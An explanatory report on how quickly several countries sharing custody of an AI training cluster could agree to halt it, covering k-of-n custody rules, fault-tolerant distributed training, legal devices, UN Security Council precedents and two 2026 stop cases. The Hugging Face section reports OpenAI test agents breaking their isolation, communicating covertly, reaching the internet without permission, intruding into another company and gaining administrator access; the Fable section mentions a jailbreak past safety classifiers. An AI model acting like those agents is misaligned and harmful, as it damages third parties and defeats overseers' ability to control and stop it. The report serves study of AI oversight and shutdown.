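# How Fast Several Countries Could Agree to Halt AI Training in an Emergency

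## What a halt requires when several countries hold the AI cluster

Under split custody, several countries hold the chips, model weights or keys that an AI training run needs, so that no one country can run it alone. The idea comes from proposals for governments to build very powerful AI together, and it is meant to keep any one of them from seizing the system. It also complicates an emergency, because a run that turns dangerous might have to stop within hours, and the countries may have to agree first. But if one country could stop the run at will, it could use that power to extract concessions from the others.

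### What the countries would share

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, thousands of specialised chips pass data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) separates this development phase from deployment, when people use the finished model and many copies can run at once.

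In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI planned a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each site would hold a copy of the model and work on its own share of the data for about five seconds. The sites would then exchange their corrections in under a quarter of a second, update the weights and begin again. The run would repeat this cycle about 1.8 million times over about 100 days.

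Governments could divide control of a training run by putting the data centres on different territories, giving each country a piece of the weights, or encrypting the weights and handing out parts of the key. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, combines all three. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the computing power. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. The paper proposes these safeguards because the United States might otherwise take full control of the data centres once the project had succeeded. Each founder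 would be a custodian, meaning a country, or a body acting for it, that holds one of the necessary parts.

Sastry and colleagues describe a stricter version, which they call speculative. Chips would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons unlock only when several authorised people take part. In one sense this spreads power, because nobody can start a risky run alone, but they also warn that it could give each party with a veto enormous power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes arrangements that are meant to give parties this power. In the simplest "mutual veto", each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power.

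### The three parts of halt time

Halt time runs from the first sign of danger to the moment the chips stop. It covers recognising the danger, deciding on a halt and carrying out the decision. These three stages follow *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025), a journal article that proposes using them to time how international organisations respond to crises. Its method also accounts for how precise and how binding the measures are. This matters because an organisation can issue a vague appeal on the first day and a binding order months later.

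The article tries out the method on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where public records show how long the three intervals can be. A later search by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, traced the first probable case to a two-year-old child in a Guinean village in late December 2013. *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak* (Grépin, 2015) reports that WHO received the first alert on 23 March 2014 and declared an international emergency on 8 August. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* reports that the UN Secretary-General created a mission to expand and coordinate the response on 19 September. By a rough count, it took three months to recognise the outbreak, 138 days to decide that it was an international emergency, and 42 more days to create the mission.

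The stages overlapped in practice. In the third week of April, WHO was already sending another medical team while its regional director for Africa was telling ministers that he hoped for containment "shortly". The 138 days show that a body can know of a danger, and even act on it, for months without taking the decision that mobilises everyone else.

The last stage could be far shorter than it was for Ebola, because stopping chips doesn't require field hospitals. The first two stages are more worrying. A decision that took 138 days would outlast the entire 100-day run in Epoch AI's plan. Split custody also makes recognition difficult. Sastry and colleagues point out that the parties who vote need to know enough about a run to judge it, but some of those details are commercially or personally sensitive. A custodian that knows little about the run may have to wait for someone else's warning.

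### How many custodians can stop a run

A single owner can act alone, as the government and the company that each stopped AI systems in 2026 did. When several custodians share control, whether a run stops depends on how many of them withdraw. Suppose a run follows a k-of-n rule, meaning it continues only if at least k of the n custodians take part. If m of them withdraw, n − m remain, and the run stops once n − m is less than k. At least n − k + 1 custodians must therefore withdraw to stop it.

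The table applies this to five custodians. Its last column uses invented times of 2, 5, 9, 30 and 70 hours for the five to recognise the danger and withdraw.

| Rule | Fewest who can keep the run going | Fewest who can stop it | Halt time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 5 hours |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 9 hours |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 30 hours |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 70 hours |

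Under 5-of-5, a halt takes only as long as the quickest custodian needs to act. That custodian also has a standing veto, a lasting power to stop the run or block a halt whenever it likes. Under 3-of-5, no single custodian has that power, but the halt must wait for a third custodian to act. The two middle columns always add up to n + 1, so each country added to the number needed to run the system, as protection against seizure, removes one from the number needed to stop it. Forethought's two-thirds rule for unlocking the weights works out to 6-of-9, so four founders could block the unlocking.

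The choice between 5-of-5 and 3-of-5 also affects the chance of halting by mistake and of failing to halt in time. Suppose each of five custodians has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing over an imagined danger. The chance of a false halt is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, under 5-of-5 and about 0.1% under 3-of-5. If the danger is real and each custodian has an independent 80% chance of acting in time, a halt is almost certain under 5-of-5 and about 94% likely under 3-of-5. On these figures 3-of-5 looks like a good trade, but the assumption of independence overstates its advantage, because custodians who rely on the same faulty monitoring would make the same mistake together.

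Another problem with 3-of-5 is that the three holders who withdraw to stop the run have enough parts between them to restart it on their own, so a halt could become a takeover. Under 4-of-5 or 6-of-9, the smallest group able to stop the run is too small to resume it without help.

### When the run carries on without a missing country

These calculations assume that the training run needs every custodian's part of the cluster. Whether it does depends on how the run is built, and much recent engineering has gone into letting runs continue after losing a part.

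In Epoch AI's plan, every site trains a copy of the model and the sites merge their results. In conventional versions of this method, the chips work in lock-step, so one missing site can stall the whole run until the operators reorganise the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google designed to remove that weakness. Separate groups of chips train their own copies and send updates to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever arrives. The synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of groups, which was one in most of the experiments. It gives any absent group a weight of zero, and training continues.

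Google DeepMind (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year on average. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional system that could already shrink when chips failed and grow back afterward. The models were small, with up to 9 billion weights, and the real chips numbered in the thousands. The team reported that training also continued after its engineers deliberately disabled entire groups.

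Whatever the treaty says, this setup amounts to a 1-of-8 rule, in which training stops only if all eight sites leave. If Forethought's eight smaller founders shared their half of the chips equally, each would hold about 6% of the total, and one founder's departure would only slow the run by roughly that much. The country hosting the synchroniser would have more leverage, since the shared version of the model is stored there. But the groups do not wait for the synchroniser between updates, and each has a complete copy of the model. A country that left could take its copy along, which defeats the purpose of splitting the weights.

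The other method divides the model's layers into stages, each at a different site. Data has to pass through every stage, so losing one stops training, which is much closer to the assumption behind a 5-of-5 rule. Even then, the interruption may be brief. *All is Not Lost* (2025) compares ways of rebuilding a lost stage on a new machine, such as from a saved copy or from a neighbouring machine that had been duplicating the work. A custodian can therefore stop the run permanently only if nobody else has a copy of its part. Governments could forbid spare copies, but then a fire or a cut cable in one country would stop the run for all.

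*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the weights apart and keeping a run stoppable are separate goals. The method splits a model into stages and periodically scrambles the boundaries between them. The current stages still fit each other, but a participant who collects them one by one ends up with parts that do not work together. In tests on two small models, repairing such a patchwork took at least 60% of the data needed to train from scratch. The design also keeps several replicas of every stage, so that one participant's exit does not halt training. It could therefore prevent theft while giving a departing country no way to stop the run. However, its security assumes that an attacker has only a small fraction of the computing power, which would not be true of a member with half the chips. Tying each country to one stage, an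 option the paper mentions, would help.

Long distances between sites also favour training methods that communicate less. Epoch AI's lock-step plan needs links with about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, so countries on different continents would have to lay a great deal of new fibre to use it. In several of the methods that communicate less, each site can work alone for long stretches. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites one run over the internet in which the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes. It reserves "decentralised" for training with no central coordinator, where the network reorganises itself after a failure and accepts replacement chips. As of 2025 nobody had built a fully decentralised version, but its proponents were already discussing the "no off-switch" problem. A joint project of governments would presumably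 keep a coordinator and could choose a design that stops when a custodian leaves, but it would have to do so deliberately and accept lower reliability.

### Legal devices for deciding faster

If custodians must act together, they can make some decisions before the emergency. International agreements do this in four ways, each with a household equivalent.

*Pre-delegated authority* is power given in advance to an official or small body to order a halt without a new vote of the members. A head teacher has similar authority if they can close the school for snow without calling a governors' meeting.

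A *standing trigger* is a condition in an agreement that starts a fixed procedure with deadlines once someone finds or declares it met. For example, a lease might give the landlord 14 days to rehouse the tenant once a surveyor declares the flat unfit to live in. The procedure still depends on the surveyor making a judgement and the landlord acting on it.

An *automatic tripwire* halts training when a measurement crosses a set threshold, with no human decision, just as a household circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. It triggers almost immediately, but only works for dangers that someone knew how to measure beforehand.

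A *reverse vote* is a rule under which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The committee of an apartment building, for example, might announce a repair levy that falls due in 30 days unless most owners vote against it. If the custodians of a training run applied this rule to halts, a proposed halt would take effect even if they were deadlocked. However, the rule gives a good deal of power to whoever may propose a halt. If any one country may do so, each country again has a veto over the run, which lasts until the others can vote.

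### Stopping training and withdrawing a model

Halting training leaves saved copies of the weights intact, and someone may already be using an earlier version of the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats restrictions on training, on use and on later modification as separate capacities. It notes that controls on training are less relevant if the dangerous system already exists.

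Some mechanisms control only the release or use of a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a multilateral body holds the key needed to release them. Researchers can continue training and testing without the key, so withholding it neither halts the run nor prevents the laboratory from misusing the model internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to control use by having a single monitored data centre perform a small part of the model's work, such as one layer. The model would be useless without that part.

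The difficulty of a halt depends more on where the model runs than on who orders the stop. Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down a system confined to data centres relatively straightforward technically. They are unsure that any method would work once a system has spread to personal computers, and the last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

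## How fast one government and one company stopped AI systems in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced an AI company to withdraw its two most capable models, the day after officials heard about a weakness in one of them. In July a second company discovered, more than three weeks after a security alert about its AI agents, that those agents had broken into a third company's systems. Neither the government nor the second company needed a foreign country's consent to act, so the two cases give a baseline for judging international bodies.

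### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

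Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

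On Friday senior officials met in the morning and then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between officials and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought there had been a misunderstanding. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. The government took about a day to decide, and the company complied less than five hours after the formal order.

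The order required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not require Anthropic to shut anything down, but it took effect immediately, and the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

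That included users in allied countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities and left them unsure what would happen next. One government had ended every other country's use of a model with a letter to one company, the kind of control split custody is meant to prevent.

The order stopped people from using the models but did not stop training. Anthropic kept the weights, its other models stayed available, and it spent part of the following weeks training a new classifier. Cutting off access to a model on one company's servers is also about the easiest kind of stop to carry out, so those five hours are weak evidence of how long it would take to stop a cluster spread over several countries.

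### Where the speed came from

Officials could move quickly that Friday because they used a power they already had, so nobody had to pass a law or hold a vote. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence to export something. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that, unlike ordinary licences, such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The letters are a domestic form of pre-delegated authority.

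It is much less clear that the power covered this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Within the United States, the rules also count only the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, and someone who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train an imitation, but the same rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June, after the models had been offline for 11 days, raised this objection.

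Custodians of a shared training run could avoid this problem by writing a power specifically for halting it. The June case suggests that they would be wise to do so, because officials in a hurry will otherwise stretch an existing power, and a custodian that dislikes the resulting order will have good grounds to ignore it.

### Disputed evidence and a slow return

Anthropic and the government never agreed in public on whether there had been a danger. On the night of the order, the company said officials had described their evidence only verbally. It later tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models, and several less capable ones found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including small and older ones. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read the report at Anthropic's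 request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Officials gave more than one account of their reasons. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said that the government had assessed the risk itself. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that another reason was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

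Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak, since the technique gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. But its tests provide no evidence about the suspected Chinese access. If that suspicion was also wrong, the order was equivalent to a false halt.

Lifting the controls took far longer than imposing them. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. By then the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Nobody had set out in advance what Anthropic had to do to restore access to its models. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department to ask which criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide.

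The models were offline for 19 days. A mistaken halt of that length would take up almost a fifth of the schedule for the 100-day training run in Epoch AI's plan. Custodians may hesitate to order a halt if they expect the restart to be slow and to depend on one government's goodwill.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident ended in a halt to training, but only after everything else had stopped. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which could carry out long series of actions on their own. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

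The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). The dates of the intrusion come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
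| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the agents and decide that the test can continue |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose security team detects them and cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network |
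| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion, and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

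Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools that search the company's security data for suspicious patterns. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this and added that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's network, six days after the intrusion had ended.

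OpenAI traced the source a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Hugging Face was safe during that week, but the tests continued and agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A victim can stop an AI system on its own machines without knowing its source, but only the system's operator can stop it everywhere.

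### Recognising the danger took longer than deciding

OpenAI took 23 days from the alert of 27 June, and nearly eight weeks from the first observations in May, to understand what its agents were doing. Once its staff took the alert of 19 July seriously, they stopped the tests within about a day. In June, the staff on call had a warning and could have stopped the test, but they looked at the evidence and judged that they did not need to. A faster way of deciding would not have helped then. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

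Each company also held only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. They made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face said its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Countries sharing a training run could easily end up in the same position, with one seeing odd behaviour on its network and another holding the records that would explain it. Requiring countries to pass on alerts within hours might save more time than speeding up a vote.

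OpenAI halted training five days after it knew that its agents were responsible. It could have done so sooner, but it dealt with the tests first and presumably saw training as less urgent. The version it found on 29 July is more worrying, because OpenAI had missed it despite owning the models and searching for more than a week. A custodian certifying to eight other governments that it had stopped everything could make the same mistake in good faith. In August, OpenAI also slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

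### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, analyzed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI causing harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Perez had started with some 1,400 incidents. Two language models from different laboratories classified each one independently, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance.

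The analysis found that when a stop had been possible but did not happen, cases of informational, economic or societal harm were mostly ones where nobody had the legal or institutional authority to order it. In such cases involving physical harm, or AI agents of any kind, what was missing was mostly the technical ability.

The 80% probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because the data include only incidents in which harm occurred and so omit any stop that came early enough to prevent it. The difference between types of harm is more useful here. A treaty can give custodians the authority to halt a run, but the systems they would most want to halt are agents, and a lack of authority was usually not the main obstacle to stopping those. The custodians would also need a cluster that stops on command.

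People with the authority and the means to stop something may still fail to act. Perez describes how an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man who had fallen in February 2026. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee did. The man died ten days later. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any custodian could also force a stop, but each might wait for another to do it.

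Perez also reviewed forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. None of the forty fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may start again. Governments sharing a training run would have to write those rules themselves.

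### Why cutting the power is slow

If a company will not or cannot stop its AI system, a government might consider cutting the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly.

They treat a power cut as the last of six steps. The developer first monitors the system, then disconnects it from the network or cancels its passwords, and then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut down the building. The government can then try to force network companies to cut the building off, and finally have the grid disconnected. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped their models themselves, so nobody had to go beyond the third step.

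The last step is weak partly because data centres are built to survive a power cut. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building, and several questions about their legal powers remain open. For a moderately dangerous system, such as a criminal hacking agent on rented machines, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

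Their paper covers the places where people use finished models, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the places where companies train them. Custodians would know exactly where a shared run was taking place, but the problems of backup power and legal uncertainty would remain. Suppose that nine countries, including the US, vote for a halt and a company operating one of the American sites refuses to comply. The US government would have no quick legal way to enforce the halt, and half of the computing power in Forethought's plan would be American. Each member would therefore need a domestic law or a contract that obliges its operators to act on a halt order at once. Operators would have to shut off the backup supply as well as the grid.

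### Proposals for an emergency power in the United States

The United States has no law designed for stopping a dangerous AI system. In June, shortly before the action against Anthropic, the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory approval, and it does not specify who may order a company to withdraw a model. The government has used requests as well as orders. Also in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest because officials asked it to.

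After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. On that description, the department could act before harm began, which would save time if the danger were real. But the Fable 5 case shows how far a government and a developer can disagree about a model's capabilities. As of early October, Congress had not enacted this or any other federal scheme for stopping AI.

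In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. By contrast, Colgan and colleagues argue that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Perez tries to address both problems with a plan that would require companies to keep every site where an agent runs stoppable. It would also give officials emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure and supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence.

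Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that it follows a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. How such a process would affect the speed of a stop depends largely on when a court becomes involved. If officials need a judge's approval first, the hearing adds to the time a halt takes. If they can act first and defend the order afterwards, the stop is as fast as it was in June, but a mistaken order lasts until the court or the government reverses it. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would limit the damage from a mistake without delaying the stop.

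For now, American officials can still use the export-control letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that until Congress acts, the government can suspend AI developers' main products with little warning.

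## The UN Security Council in emergencies

The UN Security Council has the broadest legal power of any international body to order countries to act in an emergency. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. At its quickest, the Council has acted in about a day, roughly as long as US officials took to move against Anthropic in June 2026. It has acted that quickly only when no permanent member voted against the measure.

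### Calling a meeting and passing a resolution

The Charter requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so nobody has to travel before an urgent meeting. *Chapter I* of the United Nations' rules for the Council requires the president to call a meeting if any member asks for one. The rules set no deadline in hours, only a maximum of 14 days between meetings. The presidency rotates among members each month. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) notes that a president who senses disagreement has some discretion to delay a meeting.

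Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can vote to put a subject on the agenda, and no country can veto that step. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote from 1992 on* lists votes in 2015 and 2016 in which China and Russia opposed discussing North Korea. Both times exactly nine members voted in favour, and the discussion went ahead.

A decision on what to do also needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, but it fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member with milder objections can abstain and let the measure pass.

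### Korea in 27 hours

Official records show, almost to the hour, how quickly the Council responded to the invasion of South Korea. A cable in the record of the UN Security Council's *473rd meeting* (1950) puts the attack at about 4 a.m. on 25 June 1950, when it was 3 p.m. on 24 June in New York. The later times come from the US State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea*, its *Editorial Note* on the request for a meeting, and the notes to Acheson's telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*.

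| New York time | Event | Hours since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June, 9:26 p.m. | A telegram from the US ambassador in Seoul reaches Washington | 6½ |
| 25 June, by 2 a.m. | The State Department approves a draft request and a draft resolution | 11 |
| 3 a.m. | The United States asks for a meeting | 12 |
| 2 p.m. | The Council meets | 23 |
| Shortly before 6 p.m. | The Council adopts Resolution 82 | 27 |

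Two preparations helped. The United States had written a resolution before it asked for the meeting, so members had a text to work on from the start. The UN also had its own commission in Korea, which the General Assembly had told in October 1949 to report any developments that might lead to fighting. The Secretary-General heard of the attack at midnight, cabled the commission and had its answer before the Council met, so members did not have to rely on the American account alone. Custodians of an AI training run could make similar preparations by agreeing on the text of a halt order in advance and stationing inspectors at each site.

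The Council was also lucky that the Soviet seat was empty when the meeting opened, as Time's *United Nations We Are Determined* reported. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war, still held China's seat. Nine members voted for Resolution 82 and Yugoslavia abstained. By August the Soviet delegate was back and presiding over the Council, so if North Korea had attacked two months later, the Soviet Union, its main backer, could have vetoed any response.

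The resolution called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal, but North Korea ignored it. On 27 June the Council noted this in *Security Council resolution 83* (1950) and recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack, but did not order them to, and the war went on for three years. According to the record of the Council's 476th meeting, *S/PV.476* (1950), the Soviet Union replied to the resolution that the vote had no legal force, partly because the Nationalists had cast one of the seven votes then required.

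### Condemning, ordering and enforcing

A quick resolution may only condemn an attack, so the table separates condemnations from orders that bind all countries and from permission to use force. It measures time from the start of each attack or, for COVID-19, from the day the WHO declared an international emergency.

| Emergency | Condemnation or demand | Order to all countries | Support for using force |
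|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 27 hours | None | 3 days, as a recommendation |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Same day | 4 days | 23 days at sea, 119 days on a full scale |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 day | 17 days | No authorisation for the first US strikes on Afghanistan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 153 days | None | Not applicable |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Vetoed after 1 day | None | None |

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the UN Security Council condemned the invasion in Resolution 660 and demanded an immediate withdrawal. Fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen did not take part. On 6 August the Council found that Iraq had not complied, and in Resolution 661 it told all countries to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to cut off funds. It made exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Cuba and Yemen abstained, and nobody voted against.

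The Council took only four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait to impose a worldwide trade ban, but each government still had to apply it to its own ports, banks and companies. The Council set up a committee to follow their progress and asked for a first report within 30 days. On 25 August 1990, in Resolution 665, it allowed navies to stop ships that might be breaking the ban. On 29 November, in Resolution 678, it authorised countries to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Iraq stayed, and the bombing began on 17 January, 168 days after the invasion.

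The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 followed a similar order. The Council condemned them unanimously the next day in Resolution 1368. On 28 September, in Resolution 1373, it required every country to freeze terrorists' money and make financing them a crime. It gave governments 90 days to report on what they had done. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October without waiting for the Council's permission to use force, and justified this as self-defence.

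To halt AI training, the Security Council would have to issue an order that somebody carries out. It has no engineers who could switch off a data centre, so the host government would have to do it or make a company do it. A willing government might carry out the order within hours. Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait shows how long enforcement can take when a government defies the order.

### COVID-19 and Ukraine

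The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 23 March the UN Secretary-General appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Council did not back the appeal until 1 July, when it adopted Resolution 2532. Much of the delay came from a dispute between the United States and China over whether the text should mention the WHO. Once they settled it, all fifteen members voted in favour. The prospect of a veto had been enough to delay a text whose main purpose few governments opposed, although no member cast one.

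The Council had acted faster on Ebola. In September 2014, 41 days after the WHO's emergency declaration, it declared the outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. This precedent is relevant to AI because it shows that the Council can treat a danger as a threat to peace even if no army is involved. But COVID-19 affected every permanent member directly, and two of them were blaming each other for it. An accident in an AI project run by one of two rival powers could easily divide the Council in the same way.

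In February 2022 the Council voted quickly on an emergency, but a veto kept it from acting. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. *Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg, 2022) describes how a letter from Ukraine led to a debate and a vote, which took place on 25 February. Eleven members supported a resolution against the invasion, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia, which also held the presidency that month, vetoed the resolution.

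The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about settling the dispute peacefully. The rule does not cover sanctions or military action, so a permanent member may vote on whether the Council should use either against that member. Custodians writing their own treaty could extend the duty to abstain to votes on halting AI training, so that a country could not vote on a danger at its own site.

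### How long conflicts wait for the Council's attention

Binder and Golub studied how long 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and 2016 took to reach the Council's agenda. They used survival analysis, which compares how long different cases wait for an event. Just under 30% of the episodes ever reached the agenda. The average wait was just over three years, which is an underestimate because it treats conflicts still waiting at the end of the study as if they had reached the agenda then. Waits ranged from zero to more than 27 years.

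The interests of permanent members strongly affected how quickly an episode reached the agenda. At any given time, an episode in a country bordering a permanent member was 80% less likely to reach the agenda than a comparable one elsewhere. Episodes also took longer to reach it when the country was allied with a permanent member or bought arms from one. Higher civilian deaths sped up the process, but the effect was weaker.

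Other studies disagree about how the permanent members' interests affect which conflicts the Council discusses. Lundgren and Klamberg looked at every country with a civil conflict between 1989 and 2019, year by year, and found that the Council had discussed 43 of the 84. The United States, Britain and France tended to keep conflicts involving their core interests away from the Council, while Russia and China were more likely to bring theirs to it. Conflicts that divided the permanent members were also more likely to come up, perhaps because at least one member then had a strong reason to raise them. Kroeker (2023), in *Where do Peacekeepers go*, found no clear effect of permanent members' interests on whether a conflict reached the agenda, though the estimates were imprecise.

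These studies leave out wars between countries, and they time the first formal meeting, which no permanent member can veto. The three-year average is therefore a poor guide to a sudden AI emergency, which at least one member would probably want to raise immediately. The bigger risk is delay after the meeting opens. Kroeker points out that Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire both reached the agenda fairly quickly. The Council then took less than two months to authorise a peace operation for Côte d'Ivoire and more than eight years for Burundi.

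Kroeker also examined 353 speeches about ten conflicts to see whether the style of debate explained such differences. The results were mixed, but authorisation tended to take longer when outsiders spoke about as often as Council members. With so few cases, this may only mean that harder conflicts attract more speakers.

### When the host of the AI cluster has a veto

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, only the United States and Britain could veto an order to halt the project's training run. China, France and Russia could also veto it, though they would have no part in the project.

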